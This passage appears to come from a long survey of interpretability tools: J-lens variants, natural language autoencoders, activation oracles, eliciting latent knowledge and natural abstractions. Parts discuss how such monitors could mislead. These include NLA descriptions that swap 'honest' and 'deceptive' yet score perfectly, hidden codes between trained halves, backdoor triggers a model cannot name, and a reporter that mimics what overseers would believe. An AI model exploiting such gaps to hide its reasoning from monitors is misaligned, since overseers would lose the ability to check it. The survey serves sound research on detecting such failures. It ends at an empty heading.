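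Some of the 93 per cent probably isn't part of the concept. Each concept vector came from a single prompt, so, like the deception vector, it may include incidental differences, such as the spelling and length of the word. The vectors for unspoken steps were averages over many prompts that didn't share such details, and their J-space share was higher, at 10 to 15 per cent. Part of that increase may come from using 25 J-lens vectors instead of 16 for those splits. Still, the higher share is a reason not to treat 93 per cent as a measure of how much of each concept is still unknown.

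### The workspace claim and its critics

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace that some neuroscientists propose in the human brain. In that theory, specialised systems mostly work separately, and information becomes available for speech and deliberate thought when it enters a small shared channel that all of them can read. The researchers claim that a concept in the J-space is similarly written once and read by many parts of the model. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

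The model's weights give this some support. In the middle layers, the MLPs amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, but they did not amplify the output vectors of individual neurons in this way. This measure is approximate because it tests each vector without the rest of the activation.

Anthropic also published responses from outside experts in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the brain theory, doubt that the J-space holds 25 concepts at once, because several of the words may describe a single idea. Experiments with word lists support this doubt. After reading only "shark", Sonnet had "whale", "fish" and "submarine" in its J-space. When the words in a list were unrelated, only about six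 were present at any point, and one or two in any single layer. When they belonged to one category, nearly all 80 appeared once the model had read the first few. The model apparently represented the category through its members, so counting words would greatly overstate the number of concepts.

Patrick Butlin and three other researchers on AI consciousness question the comparison itself. In the brain theory, separate modules all receive what enters the workspace. A language model may instead consist of many circuits that overlap to different degrees, and it is then unclear what broadcasting to all of them would mean. Gurnee and colleagues accept that they haven't shown that language models have separate modules.

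Much of the evidence about concepts would hold even if the workspace analogy failed. Neel Nanda has no strong opinion on the analogy, but he is convinced that models have a "cognitive space" for intermediate results, and he regards the J-space as a useful approximation to it. He also suggests why this space would be related to words. Many circuits need to use the same direction for "basketball", and any direction would work, but the model sometimes has to output the word, so the direction that produces it is a natural choice. A concept that only one circuit writes and only one other reads would have less need for a shared direction, and the J-lens might miss it.

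When Nanda's team tried to replicate the results on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, tests with several languages and with typing errors worked, but those with poetry and arithmetic failed. On two-step questions, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the unspoken step, the opposite of what the J-space account predicts. Nanda suspects that these questions were too easy, and that the other tests failed because of experimental error or because Qwen is a weaker model. For now, the evidence that models reason with unspoken words is strongest for Claude.

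### A search for words finds words

The J-lens can only give single-token labels. "Blackmail" shows up as "black", and "prompt injection" as two separate words that a reader has to put together. Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this with a template lens. They had Claude write passages in which a chosen word would come next, averaged the activations just before that word, and subtracted the average for other words. After correcting for activation values that vary together, they had vectors for about 12,700 words of any length.

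When a model was asked the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, replacing the template lens vector for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed its answer from Russian to German. Making the same swap with the J-lens vectors for the first token of each name did not. The template lens worked about equally well for long and short words, whereas the J-lens got much worse as words got longer. But someone has to choose the template lens's list of words beforehand, and like the tuned lens, it sometimes skips ahead to the model's answer. The same team also trained an experimental "oracle lens" that writes short phrases, a step towards describing activations in sentences.

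The concepts the J-lens finds also depend on the model's vocabulary. Qwen has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, including one meaning "what does it mean". Nanda and two colleagues found that such tokens tended to appear in the J-lens on ambiguous text, such as crossword clues and unexpected line breaks in poetry. Steering against their vectors made the model less likely to notice that "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" is a pun. These results are preliminary, and deleting the vectors had little effect. Nanda suspects that models with mainly English vocabularies have similar representations, which the J-lens can't show because no single token names them.

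Even a perfect list of words would leave out how the concepts relate to each other. Gurnee and colleagues note that the list "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show which concept belongs to which, or in what role. Readable neurons have the same limitation.

Another objection is that the logit lens already showed much of this. Gurnee and colleagues agree that it captures a lot of the same content and is very useful in practice. In their tests, the J-lens found a known unspoken step more often than the logit lens on all six kinds of prompt, but only modestly more often on two of them. Nanda attributes most of this advantage to the J-lens including effects on later tokens as well as the current one. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested. GPT-2 is a small, old model, and Gurnee and colleagues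 had already found the J-lens worse at predicting the next token. But the replication also reports that the J-lens did worse on a task where it should have done better, so its advantage may not extend to every model.

SAE features may fit some concepts better than J-lens vectors do, since a feature doesn't need to correspond to a token. In some middle layers, the MLPs amplified the SAE features most closely aligned with the J-space even more strongly than they amplified the J-lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues think this may mean those features are closer to the directions the model uses. Most features were not aligned with the J-space. The aligned share peaked at about 15 per cent of the dictionary, leaving out features that mainly trigger a particular next word. Many of the others concerned syntax or bookkeeping, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation. Nanda expects SAEs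 to find more of the important concepts than the J-lens does, along with many more unimportant ones.

Researchers can also use each tool to correct the other. One SAE feature was most active on technical passages, including ones about neutron capture and a conference in Tallinn, so a researcher might have labelled it "technical writing". The J-lens mapped the feature's direction to the words "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". The feature was also active on a contrived test scenario, and suppressing it there reduced how often the model called the scenario a test from 28 times in 50 to 10.

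The J-lens may miss some concepts because it is noisy. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* changes how errors pass backwards through the network when computing the Jacobian. The change gave clearer readings in early layers and revealed some relevant concepts that the J-lens had missed entirely. In October 2026, Anthropic described a further version, the J++ lens, which Kola Ayonrinde developed with Jack Lindsey. The original lens gives every token position equal weight, although some positions add a lot of noise. The J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster and combines them with learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. It also includes the R-lens improvement and filters out words that appear for no good reason.

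In Anthropic's tests, the J++ lens found unspoken steps more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens. A cleaner lens might also move some of the 93 per cent into the J-space. But the J++ lens is still a single matrix at each layer, followed by the model's vocabulary, so its readings are lists of tokens.

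## Describing a model's activations in full sentences

Unlike a list of words, a sentence has grammar, so it can show who is deceiving whom. The argument for using sentences is that complex concepts need an expressive language, and language models already write well enough to provide one. Training a model to describe activations this way is difficult because nobody has a set of activations labeled with correct descriptions.

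Researchers have found two ways around this. An activation oracle is trained to answer questions about activations, using questions whose answers researchers already know. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) doesn't need known answers, because it learns to write descriptions that a second model can use to reconstruct the activation.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed the natural language autoencoder (NLA) at Anthropic and described it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). An NLA resembles an SAE, but it represents an activation as a passage of English instead of a list of feature strengths. Both halves of an NLA start as copies of the model under study, called the target model.

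The first half, the verbaliser, receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe an activation. One token in the prompt is a placeholder, and the activation, multiplied by a constant, replaces that token's usual starting vector. The verbaliser then writes four or five short passages, under 500 tokens in all, without seeing the original text. The second half, the reconstructor, is a copy of the target model that stops at the layer the activation came from. It reads only the description and produces a guess at the original activation:

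activation h → description z → reconstruction ĥ

Training is meant to minimise the average squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖², after scaling every activation to length one. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser can't, because it outputs words, so it learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error. In the version for open models, it writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the better ones more likely. Suppose h is (0.6, 0.8). If one description leads the reconstructor to (0.8, 0.6) and another to (1, 0), the squared errors are 0.08 and 0.80, and the verbaliser becomes more likely to write descriptions like the first.

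This objective doesn't require readable English. In some early runs, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list the features a language model would probably use to predict what came next. They trained both halves on these lists before the reinforcement learning began, then used a penalty to discourage the verbaliser from drifting too far from that style. The descriptions are readable largely because of these additions, and their content starts from Claude's guesses about the features a model uses.

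### What the descriptions get right and wrong

The team trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, each on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. After the warm start, the reconstructions typically explained 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activations. By the end of training they explained 60 to 80 per cent.

To test whether the descriptions had also become more informative, the researchers used five tests where they could predict what an activation should contain, such as a user trait implied by the conversation. Scores improved during training for all three models, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification test, the Opus NLA rose from 83 to 86 per cent, so most of its accuracy came from the warm start. The Opus NLA had the lowest explained variance of the three but the best scores on four of the five tests. Differences between the models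 make that comparison hard to interpret. A language model that could read the original text would also do well on all of these tests, so they don't show that NLAs find anything a reader of the text would miss.

Many of the specific claims in the descriptions are false. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the Opus NLA named a source that wasn't in the passage. Another Claude model split the descriptions into claims and checked them against the text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) cites figures showing that 64 per cent of the Opus NLA's claims about themes were correct, compared with 28 per cent of claims about named entities and 24 per cent of claims about details. The overall rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, while the writing got worse.

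Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, which were more often true. They also deleted one claim at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim worsened it more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the results were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

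All of these error rates concern claims about the input text, which anyone can check. Researchers want NLAs mainly for claims about what the model is thinking, which have no equivalent check. Those claims may be more or less accurate than the ones about the text.

Part of the problem may be fixable. In an experiment on one Qwen model, *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* added a fact-checking reward to the usual one. The added reward reduced false names while preserving the reconstruction, but it only checked whether exact strings appeared in the text, so it couldn't correct a false claim about the model's reasoning.

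### Asking questions about activations

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, took the supervised route. A researcher gives the oracle a prompt containing placeholder tokens and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the method adds the target model's activation v to the oracle's own activation p at each placeholder:

p(new) = p + ‖p‖ · v/‖v‖

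The scaling gives the added vector the same length as the one already there, so the oracle can accept activations from different layers or differences between two activations. Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles on about a million examples. These included questions about a system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation), yes-or-no classification questions, and questions about which words came just before or after the activation.

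Supervision lets a researcher ask directly about a property of interest, and it can generalise well beyond the training questions. One test used 20 models trained to help a user guess a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle identified the word 21 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. The oracle had been trained only on activations from the original model, which had no secret word.

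The main risk is that an oracle will guess. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles weren't trained to express uncertainty, and often gave an answer when they had little information. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, blame this partly on the training data. Many questions were about details of a prompt that the activations probably didn't contain, so an oracle could only improve its answers by guessing. They wrote new questions about how a model's own reasoning would continue, which its activations might reveal. These questions, along with a few smaller changes, raised a benchmark score from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance, but the oracles still hallucinated frequently. Sampling ten answers and accepting one only when at least eight agreed raised accuracy on a secret-word test from 47 to 94 per cent, but the oracle then gave an accepted answer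 for only about a fifth of the items.

An oracle's answer can also come from the question rather than the activations. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their verbalisers to answer questions, simply rewording the questions shifted the scores by up to 10 per cent. In a test about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a confident but made-up story about users choosing a memorable brand name. An NLA receives no question, so an unexpected theme in its description is better evidence of what the activations contain. During the audit of Opus 4.6, for example, the descriptions mentioned Russian before anything in the prompt had obviously suggested it, and an auditor would have been unlikely to ask about it. But an NLA may never mention what an auditor wants to know.

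### From reconstruction to meaning

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a second model may be able to rebuild an activation from a sentence even if the sentence doesn't mean what the activation means. Successful reconstruction shows only that the sentence contains enough information to identify the activation, just as a library's shelf mark is enough to find a novel but doesn't describe its plot.

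Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a version of this. Let V be the verbaliser and R the reconstructor, and let σ be any rule that swaps texts one for one. For example, σ might exchange "honest" and "deceptive" wherever they occur. Now build a new pair that applies the swap after writing and undoes it before reading:

R(σ⁻¹(σ(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

The reconstruction and every score based on it stay the same, but a person reading the new descriptions would think the model was being honest exactly when the old ones described it as deceptive. So even a perfect reconstruction score can't guarantee that a reader will learn the truth. The proof shows that misleading NLAs with good scores can exist. It doesn't show that training is likely to produce them, and the warm start and the penalty both favour ordinary meanings.

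Zhang and Turner tested what training does by changing the warm start for a small Qwen model. In one version, they added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every description Claude had written. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence within 100 steps, presumably because a sentence that never varies takes up space without helping to identify anything. In another version, they told Claude to make every statement about the text false. The resulting NLA started far behind a normal one but finished explaining 68 per cent of the variance, against 70 per cent for the normal NLA. Only 0.7 per cent of its claims were plausible, compared with 7.6 per cent for the normal NLA.

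The two results are compatible because training removes text that is useless for reconstruction, but can keep a false statement if it varies with the activation in a way the reconstructor can learn. The reconstructor may also need very little of the description. Even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and an NLA whose warm start covered only the end of the passage still explained 67 per cent of the variance. These NLAs were small, and their descriptions were much less accurate than those of the Opus NLA, whose claims might be more reliable. Still, the plausibility of the normal NLA's claims fell from 21 to 7.6 per cent during reinforcement learning, even as its reconstructions improved.

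Denamganaï also measured what a reader can learn from the descriptions. For each of about 95 conversations, one model wrote a short true account and up to eight false versions, each with one or two claims changed. A second model then had to pick out the true account using only an NLA's description of one activation near the end of the conversation. The second model was good at telling which conversation an account came from. To test whether it could also tell the true account from the false versions, its score was compared with a baseline in which it saw the description of a different conversation. The right description closed only 12 per cent of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score for a Qwen model, and about 25 per cent for a Gemma model. With the full transcript, the second model's score was almost perfect.

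The NLA may not have caused all of this failure, since one activation doesn't necessarily contain every detail of a conversation. A general-purpose linear probe on the same Qwen activations did little better. But as with Opus, the themes were mostly right and the details mostly wrong. Auditors often need the details, such as whether the model or the user is planning to deceive.

### Private codes

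The verbaliser and reconstructor train together, so they could develop a code that the reconstructor can use but that misleads human readers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their order and translating them into French. None of these changes made the reconstruction much worse, and their effect didn't grow during training. This is good evidence against a code hidden in word choice or punctuation.

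It is weaker evidence against a code in the meaning itself. If "the text is about a book" had come to stand for an exercise routine, a French translation would carry the same false message, and the reconstructor might decode it just as well. Denamganaï's test with a different reader addresses this problem more directly. The Gemma NLA's reconstructor used the Qwen NLA's descriptions to pick out true accounts as well as Qwen's own reconstructor did, although neither did well. With the Gemma NLA's descriptions, Gemma's own reconstructor had an advantage when the true account kept its original wording, which suggests some private conventions. Those conventions don't explain why both NLAs were so poor at separating true accounts from false ones.

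### Knowledge supplied by the describing model

A verbaliser is a language model with its own knowledge, which it may add to its descriptions. If an activation represents Dallas and the description mentions Texas, the target model may also have represented Texas, or the verbaliser may have inferred it from Dallas. The description is factually true in both cases, but it correctly describes the target's reasoning only if the target represented Texas.

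Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, using two earlier methods, one of them a forerunner of activation oracles. They trained a describing model on facts about imaginary people, then gave it activations from a target model that had never learned those facts. A faithful description would have included none of those facts. Across six kinds of fact, the question-answering method gave the answer from the describing model's training 27 per cent of the time on average. When the target model had learned the facts too, the figure was 24 per cent. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so some of these matches were due to chance, but the target's knowledge seems to have made little difference.

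There is also evidence that descriptions can convey information that only the target model has learned. Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test in which only the target had learned the facts, with the attributes shuffled so that names gave no clue to them. On open models, their oracles answered about 14 per cent of open-ended questions correctly, compared with about 5 per cent for the same method without any training. On Claude Haiku 3.5, they answered about 35 per cent correctly. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave an NLA the difference between a secret-keeping model's activations and those of the original model. Its descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models tested, which the describing model's general knowledge can't easily explain.

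In ordinary use, though, the verbaliser starts as a copy of the target and has nearly all of the target's knowledge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that receiving only one activation limits how much the verbaliser can infer, but they accept that it could still describe things the activation doesn't contain.

Their main check is to edit a description and see whether the target model's behaviour changes to match. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, made the other details fit, and steered the model with

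R(edited description) − R(original description)

When the steering was strong enough, Opus stopped ending the next line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time. The result also leaves some doubt about the original description, because the reconstructor might turn any text about a mouse into a vector that promotes the word "mouse".

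A second edit avoids that objection. Opus had been asked for an odd number, but its system prompt rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steering with the difference made it choose odd numbers more often, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers as the desired answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the steering would have had the same effect if the description had captured a representation of the instructions, or a simple tendency towards one kind of output. The experiment was also fragile, and apparently couldn't be reproduced through Claude's public interface.

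### What the descriptions leave out

The reconstructions leave 20 to 40 per cent of the variance unexplained. As with SAEs, that figure doesn't measure how many concepts are missing. Some losses come from the design, because scaling activations to length one discards their original length and each NLA reads a single layer. A description also doesn't show how representations are arranged, so it might mention Thursday without revealing that the representations of the days of the week form a circle.

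Other information in the activation doesn't reach the text. Denamganaï gave Qwen multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was D. The hint sometimes changed the model's answer and sometimes matched the answer it would have given anyway. The transcripts looked alike in both cases, so a separate run without the hint was needed to tell them apart. A linear probe could distinguish the cases from the activation just before the answer. The NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint, and models reading them recovered little about whether it had changed the answer. The logit lens and an activation oracle for Gemma did no better, although the oracle received only a general request to describe the text.

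This is a more serious failure than inventing the name of a Korean chronicle, because readers can't determine the cause of an answer from a transcript and might expect an NLA to supply it. If the verbaliser never learned to mention causes, more training on text about them might help. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model can't put some of its information into words. For example, a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour, may be unable to name the trigger even when other methods can detect it.

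## Concepts that people may have no words for

An NLA can describe an activation only in English, and a model may use concepts that English has no short way to express. On the sceptical view, a capable model does at least some of its thinking in such concepts, so a human label on a vector is at best an approximation. Some concepts that lack a word are still easy to describe. English has no equivalent of the Dutch "gezelligheid", but a sentence about warmth, cosiness and good company conveys most of it. The difficult cases would be concepts that take a book to explain, or that people couldn't apply correctly no matter how long the explanation was.

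### Translating a model's ontology

In this literature, an ontology is the set of things and categories that a person or model uses to represent the world. In the Alignment Research Center report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to translate from a model's ontology into ours. They thought it possible that language models mostly use human concepts that researchers hadn't found yet, and equally possible that some of the models' thinking is quite alien and "may not have short explanations".

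Christiano and colleagues' main example is an AI system that guards a diamond. One part of it, the predictor, forecasts what a security camera will show after a given series of actions. The system carries out whichever series leads to a video that people like. Swapping the diamond for a convincing fake would also produce a good video. To forecast that video correctly, the predictor must represent the swap somehow. They therefore imagine training a second part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?"

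A person might think of the diamond's location as one variable, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The predictor might instead have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. A reporter could then translate simply by checking every point for the diamond and finding which human category that point falls into. This kind of reporter is a direct translator. But training could also produce a human simulator, which takes the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would believe.

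| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on its stand | yes | yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | no | no |
| A thief takes it after faking the camera feed perfectly | no | yes |

People can supply reliable training answers only for the first two rows, where the reporters agree. Both reporters get a perfect score on these rows, so training on those answers does not select for the direct translator. If the people labelling the examples make a mistake, training will favour the simulator, because it makes the same mistake.

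This problem can arise even with an ordinary word like "diamond", because the predictor may have no single variable that matches the word, and people can't tell which combination of its variables would be the right translation.

Christiano and colleagues consider several remedies and find a way for each to fail. One is to penalise complicated reporters, since a human simulator must contain a whole model of how people think. But that model has a fixed size, whereas the translation may get more complicated as the predictor grows, until the simulator is the simpler of the two. Another is to have AI assistants teach people what the predictor knows. That could take far more resources than training the predictor did, just as a model might need more resources to explain why a protein folds a certain way than to predict the fold. A third is to search for the most accurate model of the world that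 people could adopt and have them answer questions with it, but in the worst case that model has no variable for diamonds.

Christiano and colleagues deliberately look for the worst case, rejecting a method if they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails. They therefore show that correct training answers can't guarantee an honest reporter, but they don't show that dishonest reporters are common. They even found it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly, because translating information the predictor already has may be the most natural thing to learn.

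They also doubted that a model would differ from us in a neat way, for example by thinking only about atoms. They worried more about messy differences that people wouldn't recognise as abstractions at all. Their main evidence was that people couldn't understand much of what happened inside the language models of 2021. That evidence is weaker now, since Goodfire's results suggest that researchers can describe most individual neurons in at least some models.

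### The case for shared concepts

In 2021, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a more hopeful view, the natural abstraction hypothesis. He hypothesized that in most physical systems, only a small summary of the details affects anything far away, that everyday human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that a wide range of learners, including neural networks, will arrive at approximately the same ones.

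Balls bouncing in a sealed box illustrate the first claim. A tiny error in one ball's angle grows with every collision, so eventually nobody can predict where any ball is. The total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay the same. Anything that has to predict the box's effect on its surroundings has good reason to represent those three quantities and little reason to represent the details of individual balls.

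Wentworth also expects the available concepts to be roughly discrete. A learner may or may not have the concept of a tree, but it won't have one that differs only slightly from ours. If so, a vector that fits "tree" in most cases probably represents trees rather than a slightly different concept.

Critics accept this more readily for trees than for justice. Human ideas of justice depend partly on social instincts, which come from an evolutionary history that another kind of mind might not share. People also disagree about concepts despite having very similar brains. Traditional Polynesian navigators tracked a voyage by picturing a third island and following its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists took it for an emergency port, although the island didn't always exist. The anthropologists eventually understood the method, so the example is better evidence that concepts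 differ than that some can't be translated.

Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, separate the hypothesis from Wentworth's mathematical account of it, which could be wrong even if the hypothesis is true. They write out formal proofs of several of his theorems but criticise the programme's progress and its relevance to alignment.

The need to predict human writing gives language models another reason to learn human concepts such as "justice" and "deception", whether or not those concepts are natural in Wentworth's sense. But a model could use the human concept of deception to predict what people write, and a somewhat different concept to decide what to do. A researcher who found only the first concept and used it to check whether the model was being deceptive would get the human simulator's answer.

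### Pointing a model at one of its own concepts

If models share our concepts, good interpretability tools might be enough to align them. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposes a strategy called "Just Retarget the Search". Researchers would find the model's concept of a suitable target, such as what the user intends, and the process inside the model that searches for ways to achieve goals. They would then rewire the search process to pursue that target.

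Wentworth assumes that some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis holds, so the model has a concept of the target, and that training produces a general search process that accepts different goals. He thinks researchers would more likely have to write the target out in the model's internal language than simply find it among the model's concepts. He guesses that "user intention" would be easier to express in that language than "human values".

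The proposal requires a very accurate translation, because the model would pursue whatever the chosen vector represents, even where that differs from what people meant. Wentworth thinks a slightly wrong target could be disastrous in a superintelligent system. He also warns that the target may stop working if the system's ontology changes as it learns.

*The Pointer Resolution Problem* adds that a model may have the right concept but only in a very fuzzy form. Training puts little pressure on a model to make a concept sharper than its task requires. A model's concept of human values could be good enough for predicting text but give no clear answer in the unusual situations that a powerful system might create.

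The second assumption is also disputed. In the comments on the proposal, Rohin Shah argued that no system can compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans with 10¹⁵ operations, so most of the skill must lie in thinking of a few good plans, and that skill may be specific to the original goal. Another reader described a chess engine told to keep as many pawns as possible. Its heuristics for finding winning moves and its tables of solved endgames would no longer help. Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment, not the goal. In a maze, straight-line distance is a useful guide whatever the destination. If Shah is right about search, the model's concepts could still match ours, but there would be no single place to connect the right one.

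### Concepts from a superhuman chess player

Chess programs play far better than people, so they are a natural place to look for concepts that people lack. AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself, but The Decoder's *AlphaZero learns human concepts* describes an earlier study that found many human chess concepts in its activations. The network learned the values of the pieces first, and then a large amount of basic opening knowledge within a short period of training. This is good evidence for convergence, since AlphaZero had no human text or games to copy.

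Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that people didn't already have. They couldn't train an ordinary probe, because they had no labels for such concepts. Instead, they compared activations from lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with activations from lines it rejected, and looked for a vector v that used as few neurons as possible while satisfying

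v · z(preferred line) > v · z(rejected line)

Here z is the activation. Many such vectors could be useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them. They tested whether a concept was teachable by training another network on positions that illustrated it, then checking whether that network chose AlphaZero's moves in new positions. They tested whether the concept was novel by comparing the concept's vector with the activations produced by human games.

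Four grandmasters, each of whom had won a world championship title of some kind, then tried to solve positions that illustrated the remaining concepts. Next, they studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, and finally they tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the final set than on the first. They learned from examples of play, so they didn't need names or definitions for the concepts.

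The study therefore gives some support to both views. AlphaZero apparently had useful concepts that some of the best players in the world did not, as the sceptical view predicts, but those players could quickly learn at least part of them. We can't infer much from this about how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because Schut and colleagues had already discarded the ones that another network couldn't learn. There were also only four players and no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or from easier positions in the final set. And players could score better by choosing more of AlphaZero's moves without having the same concept.

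AlphaZero also isn't a language model. Its training favored human concepts only if they helped it win, whereas a language model learns from text in which people use their concepts. Unfamiliar concepts are therefore probably more common in AlphaZero. But an unfamiliar concept about biology or computer security might be harder to teach than one about chess, which has a small, fixed set of pieces and rules and which the grandmasters had spent their lives studying.

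Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) reach a more sceptical conclusion in a more recent chess study, *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They trained probes for six human concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to dislodge), on a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. The best probes were about 80 to 85 per cent accurate in the early layers, but accuracy typically fell to between 50 and 65 per cent by layer 15 of 18. They conclude that the network's later layers represent chess in an increasingly alien way.

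A simpler explanation is that the final layers have to produce a move, so they may drop information that earlier layers have already used. Something similar happened in the Gemma model described earlier when "legs" replaced "spiders". A failing probe shows that a human concept has become harder to read, but it can't show that an alien concept has replaced it.

The researchers' second test is harder to explain this way. They had experts label 240 positions from Chess960, a variant in which the back-row pieces start in random places. The accuracy of probes trained on standard chess was lower on these positions, falling from 84 to 72 per cent for knight outposts. The network's version of an outpost may depend on the kinds of position it was trained on, although the probes could also have learned details of standard positions unrelated to outposts.

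### Teaching models new words

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose inventing words for concepts that people and models don't share. For example, in 2017 OpenAI found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would use a new word, such as "sentiment" with a subscript M for "machine", to remind researchers that what the neuron tracks probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out.

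They assume that human and machine concepts differ, and argue that larger models won't remove the difference. The overlap may have grown while models were catching up with people, but a model that surpasses people will have knowledge they lack, so the gap should widen again. This is persuasive about knowledge but less so about concepts, because a model could prove a theorem that nobody else could prove and still use only familiar mathematical concepts.

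Hewitt and colleagues concede that people might be able to describe any machine concept in existing words, given enough of them, but object that long descriptions are awkward to use. Someone who had to replace "house" with its definition every time would struggle to talk about buildings, and would never come up with "houseboat". Their version of the sceptical view is therefore a claim about the length of descriptions, which researchers can measure.

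Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, put the idea into practice. They added a new token to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model, and froze everything else in the model. They then trained only the token's starting vector, using prompts that ended "Give me a … answer", with the new word in the gap, and responses that had some property, such as being flattering, wrong or only one sentence long. Each word had 2,100 training examples. They measured success by how much of the gap between Gemma's usual behaviour and the training examples the word closed:

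score = (result with the word − usual result) / (training examples − usual result)

Across seven properties, the new words scored 92 per cent on average. The researchers then asked Gemma, which had never seen definitions of the words, what each one meant. It described the word for wrong answers as involving a lack of complete, coherent or meaningful answers. The researchers checked such descriptions by putting them into the prompt in place of the word. Gemini's paragraph-long summaries of Gemma's answers to a questionnaire about each word scored 83 per cent, while the best single-word synonym for each property averaged 39 per cent.

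Gemma gave some strange-looking synonyms, such as "lack" for the word that produced one-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. When asked for a lack answer on how to make tiramisu, Gemma listed a few ingredients and added "Repeat". Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning one that works for models but seems unrelated to a human reader.

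That may overstate how alien "lack" is. A person asked for "a lack answer" might well guess that something should be missing from it. Other odd synonyms probably come from the method. The researchers started each new word from the vector of an existing word, and they used "single" for flattery, wrong answers and frequent use of "like". Gemma's synonyms for frequent use of "like" were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", and none scored above 5 per cent. These synonyms seem to reflect the starting word rather than what the new word was trained to mean.

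People also chose nearly all the properties in these experiments and already had words for them. The main exception was "likely", which stood for responses that Gemini would assign a higher probability than a reference response. People can define this property easily but would struggle to recognise it. With the new word in the prompt, 67 per cent of Gemma's responses had the property, compared with 28 per cent when the prompt contained five examples instead. Part of the word's learned meaning was probably brevity, since 63 per cent of the responses were also short. The experiment shows that a word can communicate such a property, but not that Gemma had the concept before training, which someone looking for undiscovered concepts would need to know.

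### Agreement between models

The transfer of "lack" from Gemma to Gemini is a small piece of evidence that models converge with one another, though both models come from Google and may have learned the association from similar training data. The transfer isn't evidence that models converge with people, and it suggests the opposite if the machine-only interpretation is right.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues tested convergence more broadly in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They gave images to vision models and the matching captions to language models, then checked whether each pair of models placed the same examples close together. More capable language models matched vision models more closely, as expected if both were approaching the same description of the world. But the best score was only about 0.16 out of 1, and the researchers left open whether the remainder was noise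 or a real difference. Their measure also compares which examples are neighbours, so two models could score well and still differ on whether a misleading but true statement counts as deception.

Lomasov and colleagues cite a finding that language models and people compress information differently even when they produce similar outputs. For an auditor, the agreement that matters is between models and people. If several models share a concept that people don't, finding the same vector in all of them would make a wrong label for it look better supported.

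### Findings that would favour each view

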